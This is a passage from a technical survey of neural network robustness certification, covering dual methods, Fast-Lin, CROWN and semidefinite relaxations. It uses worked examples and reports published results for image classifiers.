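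The best argument for dual methods is that the user can choose how much computation to use on a certificate. A single backward pass gives a bound, and further passes can tighten it towards the LP value. The bound is valid after every pass, so the user can stop at any point. In branch and bound, this lets the verifier finish early on cases that need only a rough bound. When the verifier splits a case in two, it can also start from the parent's multipliers, whereas a one-pass method has to begin afresh.

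Dual bounds are also differentiable. J is computed from the network's weights by operations that automatic differentiation can handle, so training can increase the certified margin directly, as Wong and Kolter did. An exact LP solver would have to run again for every image at every training step.

However, every dual in this section relaxes one neuron at a time, so even with more computing time, the best multipliers only recover the LP value for the given pre-activation bounds. For the two neurons, that value is 3ε, which is ε above the true value.

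## Fast-Lin and CROWN: enclosing the network between two linear functions

Linear bound propagation computes the same kind of bound as the dual methods, but by substitution alone instead of by attaching multipliers to the network's equations. It replaces each activation with a straight line, so the network becomes a chain of linear functions and is therefore linear. A short formula then gives the lowest value that a linear function takes on a ball.

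Weng and colleagues proposed this method for ReLU networks as Fast-Lin, in the same paper as their hardness result for ℓ1 balls. Later that year, *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which extends the method to other activation functions and allows a freer choice of bounding lines.

### Fast-Lin: two parallel lines around each ReLU

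Take an unstable neuron with pre-activation bounds l < 0 < u and let d = u/(u − l). Fast-Lin uses the lines

> d·y ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ d·(y − l).

The upper line is the sloping top side of the triangle relaxation, and the lower line has the same slope, d, but passes through the origin. For l = −2 and u = 3, d is 0.6, so the output lies between 0.6y and 0.6y + 1.2. For stable neurons, d is 1 if the neuron is always on and 0 if it is always off.

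In *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, Tang (2022) calls the region between the two lines a parallelogram. Its area is u·|l|, twice that of the LP relaxation's triangle, so Fast-Lin allows neuron values that the LP relaxation excludes.

Now suppose that a network's output is f = Σ wⱼzⱼ + b, a weighted sum over the neurons of the last hidden layer, and that we want a lower bound on it. Where wⱼ is positive, a small zⱼ makes f small, so the safe replacement for zⱼ is its lower line. Where wⱼ is negative, a large zⱼ makes f small, so the safe replacement is the upper line. Either way the coefficient on yⱼ becomes wⱼdⱼ, and the choice of line affects only the constant:

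> f ≥ Σ wⱼdⱼyⱼ + b − Σ wⱼdⱼlⱼ, with the last sum over unstable neurons with wⱼ < 0.

The upper bound is the same expression with the last sum over unstable neurons with wⱼ > 0.

Each yⱼ is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Substituting that sum and collecting terms gives a new weight for every neuron one layer further back, plus a new constant. The expression then has the same form as at the start, so the step can be repeated until only the input x is left. The result is f ≥ a·x + g, where a is a vector of weights and g is a number.

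### The last step over a ball

Over the ball ‖x − x̄‖ₚ ≤ ε, the smallest value of a·x is

> a·x̄ − ε‖a‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The ℓ_q norm is the dual of the ℓₚ norm, and the dual network uses it too. For an ℓ1 ball (p = 1, q = ∞), the attacker's best perturbation puts the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest absolute weight. No solver is needed for any of these norms, whereas an ℓ2 ball adds a quadratic constraint to the LP relaxation, which makes it slower to solve.

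In the two-neuron example d = 1/2, so each neuron's upper line is y/2 + ε, with y = x₁ + x₂ for the first neuron and y = x₁ − x₂ for the second. The upper bound is

> z₁ + z₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + ε + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + ε = x₁ + 2ε ≤ 3ε,

the value that the dual network also gave. The difference z₁ − z₂ brings in the sign rule, since z₂ now has a negative weight and takes its lower line:

> z₁ − z₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + ε − (x₁ − x₂)/2 = x₂ + ε ≤ 2ε.

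That bound is exact, because z₁ − z₂ equals 2ε at x₁ = x₂ = ε. On an ℓ1 ball of radius ε, the neurons' ranges shrink to [−ε, ε], and the bound on the sum becomes x₁ + ε ≤ 2ε, which is also exact.

Fast-Lin and the dual network agree beyond this example because Wong and Kolter fixed their free slope at u/(u − l), which corresponds to Fast-Lin's lower line. Weng and colleagues point out that the two procedures for bounding a layer are the same, although one is derived from a dual linear program and the other from inequalities on single neurons. Fast-Lin uses parallel lines for speed, since the upper and lower bounds can then use the same weights a.

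### Bounding every layer

Like the dual network, Fast-Lin has to bound the hidden layers one after another before it can bound the output. Bounding one output takes a single backward pass, which multiplies a vector by a matrix at each layer. Bounding all n neurons of a hidden layer takes n such passes. Run together, they multiply two n × n matrices at each layer they pass through, which takes on the order of n³ operations. For m layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues give a total on the order of m²n³. Interval arithmetic takes on the order of mn² operations, fewer by a factor of roughly mn, or about 4,000 for four layers of 1,024 neurons.

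A verifier can also combine interval and linear bounds. Tang describes an algorithm that sets, for each layer, how many layers to substitute back through when bounding it. Setting this number to zero everywhere gives interval arithmetic, and substituting back to the input at every layer gives Fast-Lin and CROWN. CROWN-IBP lies between these and takes less computation than Fast-Lin and CROWN, since it uses interval bounds for all hidden layers and substitutes back only from the output. Tang's algorithm also keeps the tighter of the interval and linear bounds at each neuron, because linear bounds are sometimes looser. For example, Fast-Lin's lower bound on z₁ + z₂ is x₁ ≥ −ε, while interval arithmetic gives 0, the true minimum.

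Weng and colleagues find the largest certifiable radius for an image with a binary search over ε of up to 15 steps, whereas Wong and Kolter used Newton's method. They also recommend bounding the margin directly, by subtracting the weights of the two classes in the last layer. Bounding the two scores separately and then subtracting is looser, because the scores may reach their worst values at different inputs.

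### How close Fast-Lin came

Weng and colleagues measured certified radii on fully connected networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, averaging over 100 test images and timing every method on a single processor core. They compared Fast-Lin with Reluplex, the exact solver of Katz and colleagues, on networks with 20 neurons per layer, the only ones Reluplex could finish in reasonable time. With two layers and a randomly chosen target class, the average distance to the nearest adversarial example in the ℓ∞ norm was 0.0777, and Fast-Lin certified an average radius of 0.0309. Across target classes and both network depths, the exact value was 2.2 to 3.4 times the certified one, a slightly wider range than the paper's claimed "2-3X". Fast-Lin took 3 to 7 milliseconds per image, and Reluplex took 38 seconds to 12.6 hours.

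Fast-Lin was compared with two versions of linear programming. The first solved LPs for every neuron in every layer, and the second used Fast-Lin's bounds for the hidden layers and solved an LP only for the output. On networks with two or three layers of 1,024 neurons, only the second version was feasible, and Fast-Lin's radii were smaller than the LP's by 9% to 10% in the ℓ∞ norm and 12% to 17% in the ℓ2 norm. On the 20-neuron networks, where the first version was used, Fast-Lin's ℓ2 radii were up to 34% smaller.

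The paper reports a speed-up of 33 to 14,000 times over these methods. The 14,000 comes from comparing Fast-Lin with solving LPs at every layer of a network with 20 neurons per layer, and the 33 is for Fast-Lip, another method in the same paper. On the 1,024-neuron networks, Fast-Lin was roughly 40 to 3,300 times as fast as the output LP, with the largest factors in the ℓ2 norm. For most purposes, a hundredfold speed-up is worth a radius that is a tenth smaller, and the LP was not feasible for networks with more than 4,000 neurons.

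Fast-Lip bounds the margin's gradient instead of the margin. If the gradient's dual norm is at most K everywhere in the ball, moving the input by ε can't lower the margin by more than Kε, so dividing the clean margin by K gives a safe radius. To find K, Fast-Lip bounds each entry of the gradient separately over all on/off patterns of the unstable neurons. On two-layer networks in the ℓ1 norm, its average certified radius was 5.10, compared with 4.47 for the LP and 3.88 for Fast-Lin. On a four-layer network in the ℓ∞ norm, it certified only about a third of Fast-Lin's radius, and on the CIFAR-10 networks a much smaller fraction.

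Fast-Lin's bounds also loosen with depth. The best attack gives an upper limit on the true radius. For MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, that limit was 4 times Fast-Lin's certified ℓ∞ radius with two layers, 7 times with three and 16 times with four. Part of the gap may come from the attack overestimating the true radius, but on the small networks the attack came within about 20% of Reluplex's exact value, so Fast-Lin's loose bounds are more likely to explain most of the gap.

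When Weng and colleagues trained the MNIST networks on adversarial examples of ℓ∞ radius 0.3, Fast-Lin's average certified radius rose from 0.022 to 0.173 on the three-layer network and from 0.008 to 0.112 on the four-layer network. They describe these bounds as close to the 0.3 used in training, which overstates them. The larger radii could come from networks that are more robust, from networks whose neurons are easier to bound, or from both.

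### CROWN: lines with different slopes

Fast-Lin's algebra needs a lower line and an upper line for each neuron, but nothing in it requires them to be parallel, or the activation to be a ReLU. CROWN drops both restrictions. For each neuron j, with activation function h and bounds l and u, it needs four numbers such that

> sⱼy + tⱼ ≤ h(y) ≤ Sⱼy + Tⱼ for every y between l and u.

The small letters belong to the lower line and the capitals to the upper one. To bound c·y⁽ᴸ⁾ from below, where c picks out a margin or a single neuron, start with the row vector a = c and the constant g = 0. Then, for k = L, L − 1, …, 1:

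1. Substitute the layer equation. Set â = aW⁽ᵏ⁾ and add a·b⁽ᵏ⁾ to g. The bound is now â·z⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + g.
2. If k = 1, stop, because z⁽⁰⁾ is the input.
3. Otherwise replace each activation in layer k − 1. If âⱼ ≥ 0, set aⱼ = âⱼsⱼ and add âⱼtⱼ to g. If âⱼ < 0, set aⱼ = âⱼSⱼ and add âⱼTⱼ to g.

The lower bound is â·x̄ + g − ε‖â‖_q. The upper bound is obtained by swapping the two lines in step 3 and adding the norm term instead of subtracting it.

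When s = S, the recursion reduces to Fast-Lin. When the slopes differ, the weights for the upper and lower bounds also differ, so CROWN propagates two sets of matrices back through the network, where Fast-Lin propagates one, and takes about twice as long. The steps use only a layer's weights, so later work could extend the recursion to convolutional, recurrent and attention layers.

DeepPoly, a verifier that Singh and colleagues published in 2019, stores one lower and one upper linear inequality for each neuron and substitutes them backwards, much as CROWN does. It comes from abstract interpretation, a branch of program analysis that runs a program on sets of values instead of single ones.

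### Lines for sigmoid and tanh

The sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent are both S-shaped: convex for negative y, where the curve bends upwards, and concave for positive y, where it flattens out. A convex curve lies below the chord that joins two of its points and above each of its tangents, and for a concave curve it is the other way round. Zhang and colleagues use this to find the lines in three cases:

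- If l ≥ 0, the curve is concave on the whole range. The upper line is a tangent at any point d between l and u, and the lower line is the chord between the end points (l, h(l)) and (u, h(u)).
- If u ≤ 0, the curve is convex. The chord becomes the upper line, and a tangent at any d in the range becomes the lower line.
- If l < 0 < u, the upper line starts at the left end point and touches the curve at some d ≥ 0. The lower line passes through the right end point and touches the curve at some d ≤ 0.

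In the mixed case, the point where the upper line touches solves

> (h(d) − h(l))/(d − l) = h′(d),

which equates the slope of the line from the left end point with the slope of the curve. The equation has no closed solution, so a binary search finds d. The line is valid on both sides of zero. To the right the curve is concave and stays below its tangent. To the left the curve is convex and stays below the chord from l to 0, and that chord lies below the line. If the search returns a d beyond u, the chord between the end points is a valid and tighter upper line.

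For tanh on the range [−1, 2], the upper line touches the curve near y = 0.46 with slope 0.82, and the lower line touches it near y = −0.77 with slope 0.58. A binary search finds these points only approximately, so a careful implementation should stop on the side that gives a steeper line. A steeper line through the same end point still bounds the curve, but a flatter one cuts through it and invalidates the proof.

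The same paper applies these rules to the arctangent and mentions leaky ReLU, ELU and softplus as further candidates. The dual of Dvijotham and colleagues also handles smooth activations. For the same l and u, its best bound is at least as tight as CROWN's, because the region between CROWN's two lines contains the whole curve and other points too. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the two methods experimentally.

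### Choosing the lower slope for a ReLU

For an unstable ReLU, the upper side of the triangle is the best single upper line, so CROWN keeps it. Below the ReLU there is a choice. Any line ay with a between 0 and 1 is valid, and a is the same free slope α that appeared in the dual network. Zhang and colleagues choose it by area. The region between ay and the ReLU has area

> (a·l² + (1 − a)·u²)/2,

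made up of a triangle to the left of zero and another to the right. This is linear in a, so one of the extremes always has the smallest area. The rule is therefore a = 1 if u ≥ |l| and a = 0 if u < |l|. In the first hidden layer, where the range is centred on the neuron's clean value, this means a = 1 if the neuron is on at the clean input and a = 0 if it is off. Zhang and colleagues call the rule adaptive because it decides neuron by neuron.

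A smaller area does not guarantee a tighter bound. For a single neuron, the true minimum of ReLU(y) is 0 whenever the range of y includes zero.

| Lower bound on ReLU(y) | y in [−3, 1] | y in [−1, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lin | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| CROWN, adaptive rule | 0 | −1 |
| Interval arithmetic | 0 | 0 |

On [−3, 1], Fast-Lin's lower line is y/4, which falls to −0.75 at y = −3. CROWN's adaptive rule uses the horizontal line instead and gives the exact minimum, 0. On [−1, 3], Fast-Lin's line is 3y/4, which falls to −0.75 at y = −1, while the adaptive rule uses the line y, which falls to −1. CROWN is therefore looser than Fast-Lin on this interval, and both are looser than interval arithmetic, which gives 0.

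Whether a = 0 is the better choice depends on what the rest of the network does with y. For example, if y still ranges over [−1, 3] and a second neuron makes the output ReLU(y) − ReLU(y + 1), that neuron is always on. The output then equals ReLU(y) − y − 1, whose true minimum is −1. Replacing ReLU(y) with the lower line ay gives a bound equal to the minimum of (a − 1)y − 1 over this range. Slope 1 gives the exact value of −1, Fast-Lin's slope of 3/4 gives −1.75, and slope 0 gives −4. The best slope for a neuron depends on the objective, so no rule that uses only l and u can always find it.

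The choice of slope can greatly affect the bound, as the two-neuron network shows. There u = |l| = 2ε, so every slope leaves the same area and the rule as written gives a = 1. The lower bound on z₁ + z₂ is then (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ ≥ −2ε, which is even looser than Fast-Lin's −ε. Later verifiers treat the slopes as variables and optimise them for each objective, a method known as α-CROWN.

### Quadratic bounds

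The enclosing functions do not have to be straight. Zhang and colleagues also describe a variant, CROWN-Quad, that allows a term in y². For a ReLU, one valid choice is the parabola

> y(y − l)/(u − l) ≤ ReLU(y),

which passes through all three corners of the triangle, (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), and stays below the ReLU in between. Its lowest point is −l²/(4(u − l)), so on the single neuron above it gives −0.56 for [−3, 1] and −0.06 for [−1, 3]. For the two-neuron network it gives z₁ + z₂ ≥ −ε/2, better than either Fast-Lin or the adaptive rule.

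After one substitution, however, the bound is a quadratic function, and its minimum is easy to find only if the function is convex. Where a neuron's weight is positive, an upward-opening parabola keeps it convex. Where the weight is negative, the method needs an upper bound on the ReLU, and multiplying an upward-opening parabola by the weight makes it open downwards. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a parabola only for the lower bound on the ReLU and keep the straight line for the upper bound, so the variant cannot improve on 3ε for the maximum of z₁ + z₂.

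Depth limits the quadratic bounds more severely. In a network with one hidden layer, one substitution gives a quadratic in the input, which the verifier can minimise over the ball. In a deeper network, one substitution gives a quadratic in the outputs of an earlier hidden layer. Zhang and colleagues stop substituting at that point and let each output range over its own interval, which discards the dependence between neurons that substitution is meant to preserve.

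The quadratic version also has no closed formula for the minimum, so Zhang and colleagues use projected gradient descent, which they report usually converges within a few iterations. But descent approaches the minimum from above, so stopping it early gives no proof, as with an LP solver.

### What the adaptive rule gained

Zhang and colleagues tested CROWN on the ReLU networks from the Fast-Lin paper, with the same 100 images and random target classes, again on one processor core. The table gives average certified ℓ∞ radii for CROWN with the adaptive rule. The best attack value is the average size of the smallest adversarial changes that the attack algorithm found, so the true average radius lies between it and the certified values. Each network's size is written as its number of layers and the number of neurons in each hidden layer.

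| Network | Fast-Lin | CROWN | Gain | Best attack | Time per image, Fast-Lin / CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 1,024 | 0.0308 | 0.0335 | 9% | 0.129 | 0.18 s / 0.17 s |
| MNIST, 3 × 1,024 | 0.0222 | 0.0258 | 16% | 0.148 | 0.78 s / 1.4 s |
| MNIST, 4 × 1,024 | 0.0082 | 0.0100 | 21% | 0.130 | 1.5 s / 3.6 s |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 2,048 | 0.0017 | 0.0021 | 25% | 0.024 | 20 s / 37 s |
| CIFAR-10, 6 × 2,048 | 0.0009 | 0.0011 | 27% | 0.019 | 28 s / 49 s |
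| CIFAR-10, 7 × 1,024 | 0.0013 | 0.0017 | 26% | 0.022 | 9 s / 17 s |

The paper's main table shows a gain of up to 26%, its headline figure, and the fuller results in the appendix reach 28%. The gain was similar in the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms. It grew with depth, from under 10% with two layers to about 25% with five or more, as expected if each layer's tighter bounds also help every layer after it. CROWN was ahead on average for every network, norm and type of target in these tables, so cases where Fast-Lin's slope is better, such as y in [−1, 3], did not outweigh the others in practice.

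The gain is small, though, compared with the gap that remains. On the networks with four or more layers, the smallest perturbation the best attack found was still 11 to 16 times CROWN's certified radius. These networks are a severe test because none were trained to be certifiable.

Zhang and colleagues report that, on networks small enough for Reluplex, CROWN with the adaptive rule, and the quadratic variant on two-layer networks, gave the largest certified radii. This can only mean the largest among the fast methods. Solving the LP exactly at every layer can never give looser bounds, because it uses the full triangle, which lies inside the regions that both variants allow.

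Speed is the best argument for these methods. CROWN certified a non-zero radius for a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one core, without a solver.

Zhang and colleagues also trained networks with tanh, sigmoid and arctan activations. Their accuracies were similar to those of the ReLU models, except for the sigmoid networks on CIFAR-10, which were much less accurate and were left out. On the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the average certified ℓ∞ radius was 0.00055 with both tanh and arctan, compared with 0.00114 with ReLU, and certification took about a fifth longer than with the adaptive ReLU rule. For a three-layer MNIST network, the main table gives radii of 0.0118 for tanh, 0.0212 for sigmoid and 0.0136 for arctan, compared with 0.0258 for ReLU. The appendix lists the same tanh, sigmoid and arctan values under a four-layer network, so the MNIST comparison with ReLU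 is uncertain.

The smaller radii could mean that smooth networks are less robust or just that they are harder to bound. Deciding between these explanations would require the true radius, or at least an attack on the same networks, and the paper reports neither for tanh, sigmoid or arctan. The experiments do show that one backward recursion, with only the bounding lines changed, yields non-trivial certificates for all four activation functions.

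## Semidefinite relaxations: bounding neurons jointly

Dual methods, Fast-Lin and CROWN all relax one neuron at a time, and none of them gives a bound below 3ε on the two-neuron network, but a semidefinite program (SDP) can. An SDP optimizes a linear function of the entries of a symmetric matrix, subject to linear constraints on those entries and the condition that the matrix is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. This condition links all the entries, so if they stand for products of neuron values, it links the neurons too. The problem is convex, and standard solvers find its optimum in polynomial time.

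The papers on SDPs bound the rival class's lead over the true class from above, so lower bounds are better here.

### Bounding the gradient

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, proposed an SDP certificate for networks with one hidden layer. Let f(x) = v·h(Wx) be the rival's lead, where h is the activation function. Within an ℓ∞ ball, f cannot rise by more than ε times the largest ℓ1 norm of its gradient, which is also the idea behind Fast-Lip. The gradient is Wᵀ(v ∘ s), where s lists the slopes of the activations at x and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. The method ignores how s depends on x and lets every slope take any value in [0, 1]. The ℓ1 norm of a vector is its largest dot product with a vector t whose entries lie in [−1, 1], so

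> f(x) ≤ f(x̄) + ε · max t·Wᵀ(v ∘ s), over s in [0, 1]ᵐ and t in [−1, 1]ᵈ.

The products of s and t make this maximisation non-convex, and it closely resembles MAX-CUT. Goemans and Williamson had relaxed MAX-CUT to an SDP in 1995, and the same device works here. Substitute s = (1 + r)/2, so that r also lies in [−1, 1], and stack 1, t and r into one vector w of length D = 1 + d + m. The objective becomes ¼·wᵀMw for a matrix M built from the weights. The products wᵢwⱼ form a matrix P = wwᵀ, which is positive semidefinite and has no diagonal entry above 1. Keeping only these two properties gives the SDP

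> maximise Σ MᵢⱼPᵢⱼ subject to P positive semidefinite and Pᵢᵢ ≤ 1.

Its dual is an eigenvalue problem. Attach a multiplier cᵢ ≥ 0 to each diagonal constraint, which turns the objective into Σcᵢ plus the same sum with M − diag(c) in place of M. The diagonal entries of P add up to at most D, so this second part is at most D times the largest eigenvalue λ of M − diag(c), or 0 if λ is negative. Hence, for every c ≥ 0,

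> f(x) ≤ f(x̄) + (ε/4)·(Σcᵢ + D·max(λ, 0)).

Any choice of c gives a valid bound, and evaluating the bound takes one eigenvalue computation, so training can minimize it along with the classification loss. For a network with 500 hidden units trained this way, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that no ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.1 can raise the error on MNIST above 35%.

Neither x̄ nor ε appears in the SDP, so one solution for each pair of classes works for every image. Ten classes make 45 pairs, and solving them all took around eight hours for one network, at about ten minutes per pair. But the bound includes combinations of slopes that no input near the image produces. It is also hard to extend to deeper networks, because their gradients multiply the slopes of several layers, so the objective is no longer quadratic.

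### The ReLU as three constraints

The second relaxation by Raghunathan and colleagues, published later in 2018, bounds the network's output directly. For a ReLU with input y and output z, the equation z = max(y, 0) is equivalent to

> z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z(z − y) = 0.

The quadratic equation forces z to equal either 0 or y, and the two inequalities make it the larger of the two. An interval constraint p ≤ x ≤ q can also be written as a quadratic inequality, (x − p)(x − q) ≤ 0, or x² ≤ (p + q)x − pq.

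Take one hidden layer with y = Wx, and stack the constant 1, the inputs and the hidden outputs into a vector (1, x, z). Let P be the matrix of all products of its entries, and write P[x], P[z], P[xz] and so on for the entries that stand for those products. Every constraint is now linear in P:

> maximise Σ cᵢP[zᵢ] subject to
>
> P[zᵢ] ≥ 0 and P[zᵢ] ≥ Σⱼ WᵢⱼP[xⱼ],
>
> P[zᵢ²] = Σⱼ WᵢⱼP[xⱼzᵢ],
>
> P[xⱼ²] ≤ (pⱼ + qⱼ)P[xⱼ] − pⱼqⱼ,
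>
> P[1] = 1 and P positive semidefinite.

A matrix of products has rank one because every row is a multiple of the same vector. Requiring rank one would make the program equivalent to the original problem and just as hard to solve. The relaxation drops the rank condition but keeps positive semidefiniteness, which every matrix of products satisfies. Each real input therefore still corresponds to a feasible P, so the maximum is a valid upper bound.

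Extending the relaxation to deeper networks requires only a longer vector, (1, x, z⁽¹⁾, …, z⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾), and a copy of the ReLU constraints for each hidden layer. An ℓ2 ball requires one constraint on the sum of the squared changes to the input, which is also linear in P.

The multi-layer program also includes an interval constraint for every hidden neuron, P[z²] ≤ (p + q)P[z] − pq, where p and q bound the neuron's output. Raghunathan and colleagues computed these bounds with interval arithmetic. Without these constraints, the program still has a finite optimum, but in their experiments it left more than 90% of test images uncertified. With them, it left at most 20% uncertified on each of three MNIST networks.

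### Neurons as vectors

A matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when its entries are the dot products of some set of vectors, so the SDP replaces every number in the network with a vector. Let E be the vector for the constant 1, and let X, Y and Z be the vectors for an input, a pre-activation value and an output. Since P[1] = 1, E has length one. A neuron's value is the projection of its vector on E, so z = E·Z, and P[z²] is the squared length ‖Z‖². When P has rank one, all the vectors lie on one line, whereas the SDP lets them point in any direction.

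The interval constraint on an input says that X lies in a ball centred at E(p + q)/2 with radius (q − p)/2. The equation z² = zy becomes ‖Z‖² = Z·Y, so Z is perpendicular to Z − Y. The points Z with this property form a sphere that has the segment from the origin to Y as its diameter. Its centre is Y/2 and its radius ‖Y‖/2, so the largest projection that Z can have on E is

> z ≤ (y + ‖Y‖)/2.

If Y is parallel to E, then ‖Y‖ = |y| and the right-hand side is exactly ReLU(y). All the slack comes from Y being longer than its projection onto E, so any constraint that shortens Y tightens the bound. In the second hidden layer, Y is a weighted sum of first-layer vectors Z, so interval constraints on hidden neurons help by limiting the lengths of those vectors.

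### The two neurons: about 2.41ε

In the two-neuron network, both inputs lie between −ε and ε, so ‖X₁‖ ≤ ε and ‖X₂‖ ≤ ε. The neurons' inputs have vectors X₁ + X₂ and X₁ − X₂. Adding the bound above for both neurons gives

> z₁ + z₂ ≤ E·X₁ + (‖X₁ + X₂‖ + ‖X₁ − X₂‖)/2.

The first term is at most ε. For the others, the parallelogram law states that

> ‖X₁ + X₂‖² + ‖X₁ − X₂‖² = 2‖X₁‖² + 2‖X₂‖² ≤ 4ε².

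Two numbers whose squares add up to at most 4ε² have a sum of at most 2√2·ε, reached when they are equal. The bound is therefore

> z₁ + z₂ ≤ ε + √2·ε = (1 + √2)ε ≈ 2.41ε.

The SDP attains this value with X₁ = εE and X₂ of length ε perpendicular to E. Both neurons then have input value ε and input vectors of length √2·ε, so each output can reach (1 + √2)ε/2, about 1.21ε. No real input corresponds to this solution, because the second input has value 0 but squared length ε², which only a matrix of rank above one allows.

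The same formula gives the LP value, 3ε, if both lengths are 2ε. This is impossible in the SDP because ‖X₁ + X₂‖ = 2ε requires X₁ = X₂, which makes X₁ − X₂ zero. The LP relaxation links the two neurons only through the values of their shared inputs, while the SDP also links them through squares and products. If the true class has a constant score of 1, the SDP certifies every ε below √2 − 1, about 0.414, compared with 1/3 for the LP and a true limit of 1/2.

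The gradient bound also gives (1 + √2)ε here, by nearly the same calculation, but it adds this amount at every input. With the clean input at (−10, 0) and ε = 1, both neurons are off over the whole ball and the true maximum is 0. The gradient bound is still 2.41, while the SDP relaxation gives 0.1, or 0 if the verifier first sets the outputs of stable off neurons to zero.

### One neuron: the triangle is tighter

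For a single ReLU, the comparison with the LP comes out the other way. If its input lies between l and u, then ‖Y‖² ≤ (l + u)y − lu, and the SDP allows

> z ≤ (y + √((l + u)y − lu))/2.

This curve is concave and passes through both ends of the triangle's upper side, (l, 0) and (u, u), so it never falls below that side. With l = −1 and u = 3, at y = 0, the triangle allows outputs up to 0.75, and the SDP allows up to √3/2, about 0.87. The difference grows as the range becomes more lopsided. With l = −1 and u = 100, the limit at y = 0 is 0.99 for the triangle and 5 for the SDP. When u = |l|, as for both neurons in the example above, the curve coincides with the triangle's upper side.

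The SDP can therefore give a worse certificate than the LP. Suppose the rival's lead is z − 0.75y, which can happen if another neuron that is always on passes y forward. For y in [−1, 3], the true maximum is 0.75. The LP gives exactly 0.75, while the SDP gives 0.875.

The remedy is to add the triangle's upper line to the SDP as the constraint P[z] ≤ u(P[y] − l)/(u − l), which is linear in P. The enlarged program includes every constraint of the LP, so it is never looser than the LP for the same pre-activation bounds. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts* (Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2021) combines the two relaxations in this way. *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations* (Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio) goes further with the reformulation-linearisation technique, which multiplies pairs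 of valid linear inequalities and replaces the resulting products with entries of P.

### A gap that grows with the network

Raghunathan and colleagues extend the two-neuron example to a theorem about random networks. Let W have m rows and d columns, with each entry chosen at random as +1 or −1, and maximise the sum of the m hidden outputs over the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around zero. The LP value is at least md/2. With high probability, the SDP value is at most a constant times (m√d + d√m).

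Each neuron's input ranges from −d to d, so at x = 0 the LP's triangle relaxation allows every neuron to output d/2 at once.

The SDP half is a short argument about vectors. Let T be the sum of the squared lengths ‖Zᵢ‖².

1. Since zᵢ ≤ ‖Zᵢ‖, the sum of the m outputs is at most √(mT).
2. Since ‖Zᵢ‖² = Zᵢ·Yᵢ, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality shows that T is at most Σ‖Yᵢ‖².
3. The matrix W turns the input vectors into the Yᵢ, so Σ‖Yᵢ‖² is at most ‖W‖²·Σ‖Xⱼ‖² ≤ ‖W‖²d, where ‖W‖ is the most by which W can stretch a vector.

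Together these give a bound of ‖W‖√(md). The LP value depends on the sum of the absolute weights, while the SDP value depends on ‖W‖, the most that W can stretch a vector. When the weights are random signs, ‖W‖ is only of order √m + √d, because the rows of W point in different directions and no single input can align with all of them.

For m = d = 784, ‖W‖ is close to 2√784 = 56, so the SDP value is at most about 44,000. The LP value is at least 307,000, which is at least about seven times the SDP value. For any corner x of the ball, the outputs at x and −x add up to Σ|yᵢ|, or about 0.8·m√d, so the larger output is at least 0.4·m√d, or roughly 8,800. The SDP value is therefore at most about five times the true maximum.

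This case favours the SDP. Every neuron is maximally unstable, all the output weights are positive, and every range is symmetric, so the triangle relaxation has no advantage on single neurons. Training can produce networks with few unstable neurons, where the two bounds can differ much less.

### When the SDP is exact

If the SDP's only optimal matrix has rank one, every vector is parallel to E and the bound is the true worst case. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) examines when this happens in a variant of the usual problem. In this variant, the goal is to find the smallest ℓ2 change to x̄ that brings the last hidden layer's output within a distance ρ of a chosen target ẑ. An ordinary attack, which only has to push the output across the boundary between two classes, is the limiting case in which ρ grows without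 bound and the target recedes, because a very large ball approximates a half-space near its edge.

For a single ReLU with a target of 1, his theorem shows that the SDP is loose exactly when x̄ ≤ 0 and ρ lies between 1/(1 + |x̄|) and 1. For x̄ = −1, the smallest input change that brings the output to at least 1 − ρ is 2 − ρ. The SDP gives a lower bound on this distance, so a smaller value is looser. For ρ below 0.5, the SDP value is exact. For ρ between 0.5 and 1, his geometry gives an SDP value of √(3 − 3ρ²), which at ρ = 0.9 is 0.75, well below the true 1.1. Once ρ reaches 1, the clean input already meets the target and both values are zero.

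The proof is geometric. Fixing the output condition confines X to a region bounded by a hyperboloid, and the SDP finds the point in this region nearest to x̄E. The relaxation is exact if and only if that point lies on the hyperboloid's axis, which runs along E. If x̄E is too far away, a point on the side of the hyperboloid is nearer, and the SDP returns that point even though no real input corresponds to it.

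Zhang proves that the relaxation is exact for a whole hidden layer in two cases. In the first, the clean input already meets the target, so the answer is zero. In the second, ρ must be small compared with the smallest entry of ẑ, and ẑ must not be too far from the clean pre-activation values. The second condition uses the inverse of WWᵀ, so the layer can have no more neurons than inputs. It also ensures that every neuron is on at any output that meets the target, so the theorem has little bearing on the usual margin problem, in which an attacker may turn some neurons off.

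With more than one hidden layer, the relaxation is usually loose. Zhang explains this with a network that applies ReLU twice to one number, which is equivalent to applying it once. In his problem, the second layer replaces a ball around the target with a hyperboloid, making the nearest point less likely to lie on the axis. The output bound also loosens. With the input range [−1, 3] and y = 0, a single ReLU's output can reach 0.87 in the SDP. The first ReLU can also produce a vector Z₁ with projection 0.75 and length 1.5, which satisfies every constraint, including the interval constraint for outputs between 0 and 3. The second ReLU can then output (0.75 + 1.5)/2 = 1.125. The triangle relaxation's limit stays at 0.75 because the second ReLU is always on. Treating stable neurons exactly would avoid the problem in this case, but unstable neurons in later layers leave the same kind of slack.

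His experiments on MNIST agree with the theory. On a convolutional network, the SDP was exact in 100% of cases with only the first layer and in none with two or more. On a small network with one hidden layer, he used the variant with finite ρ to approach the ordinary attack problem. The solutions were real adversarial examples even where the relaxation was loose.

### Quadratic constraints for other activations

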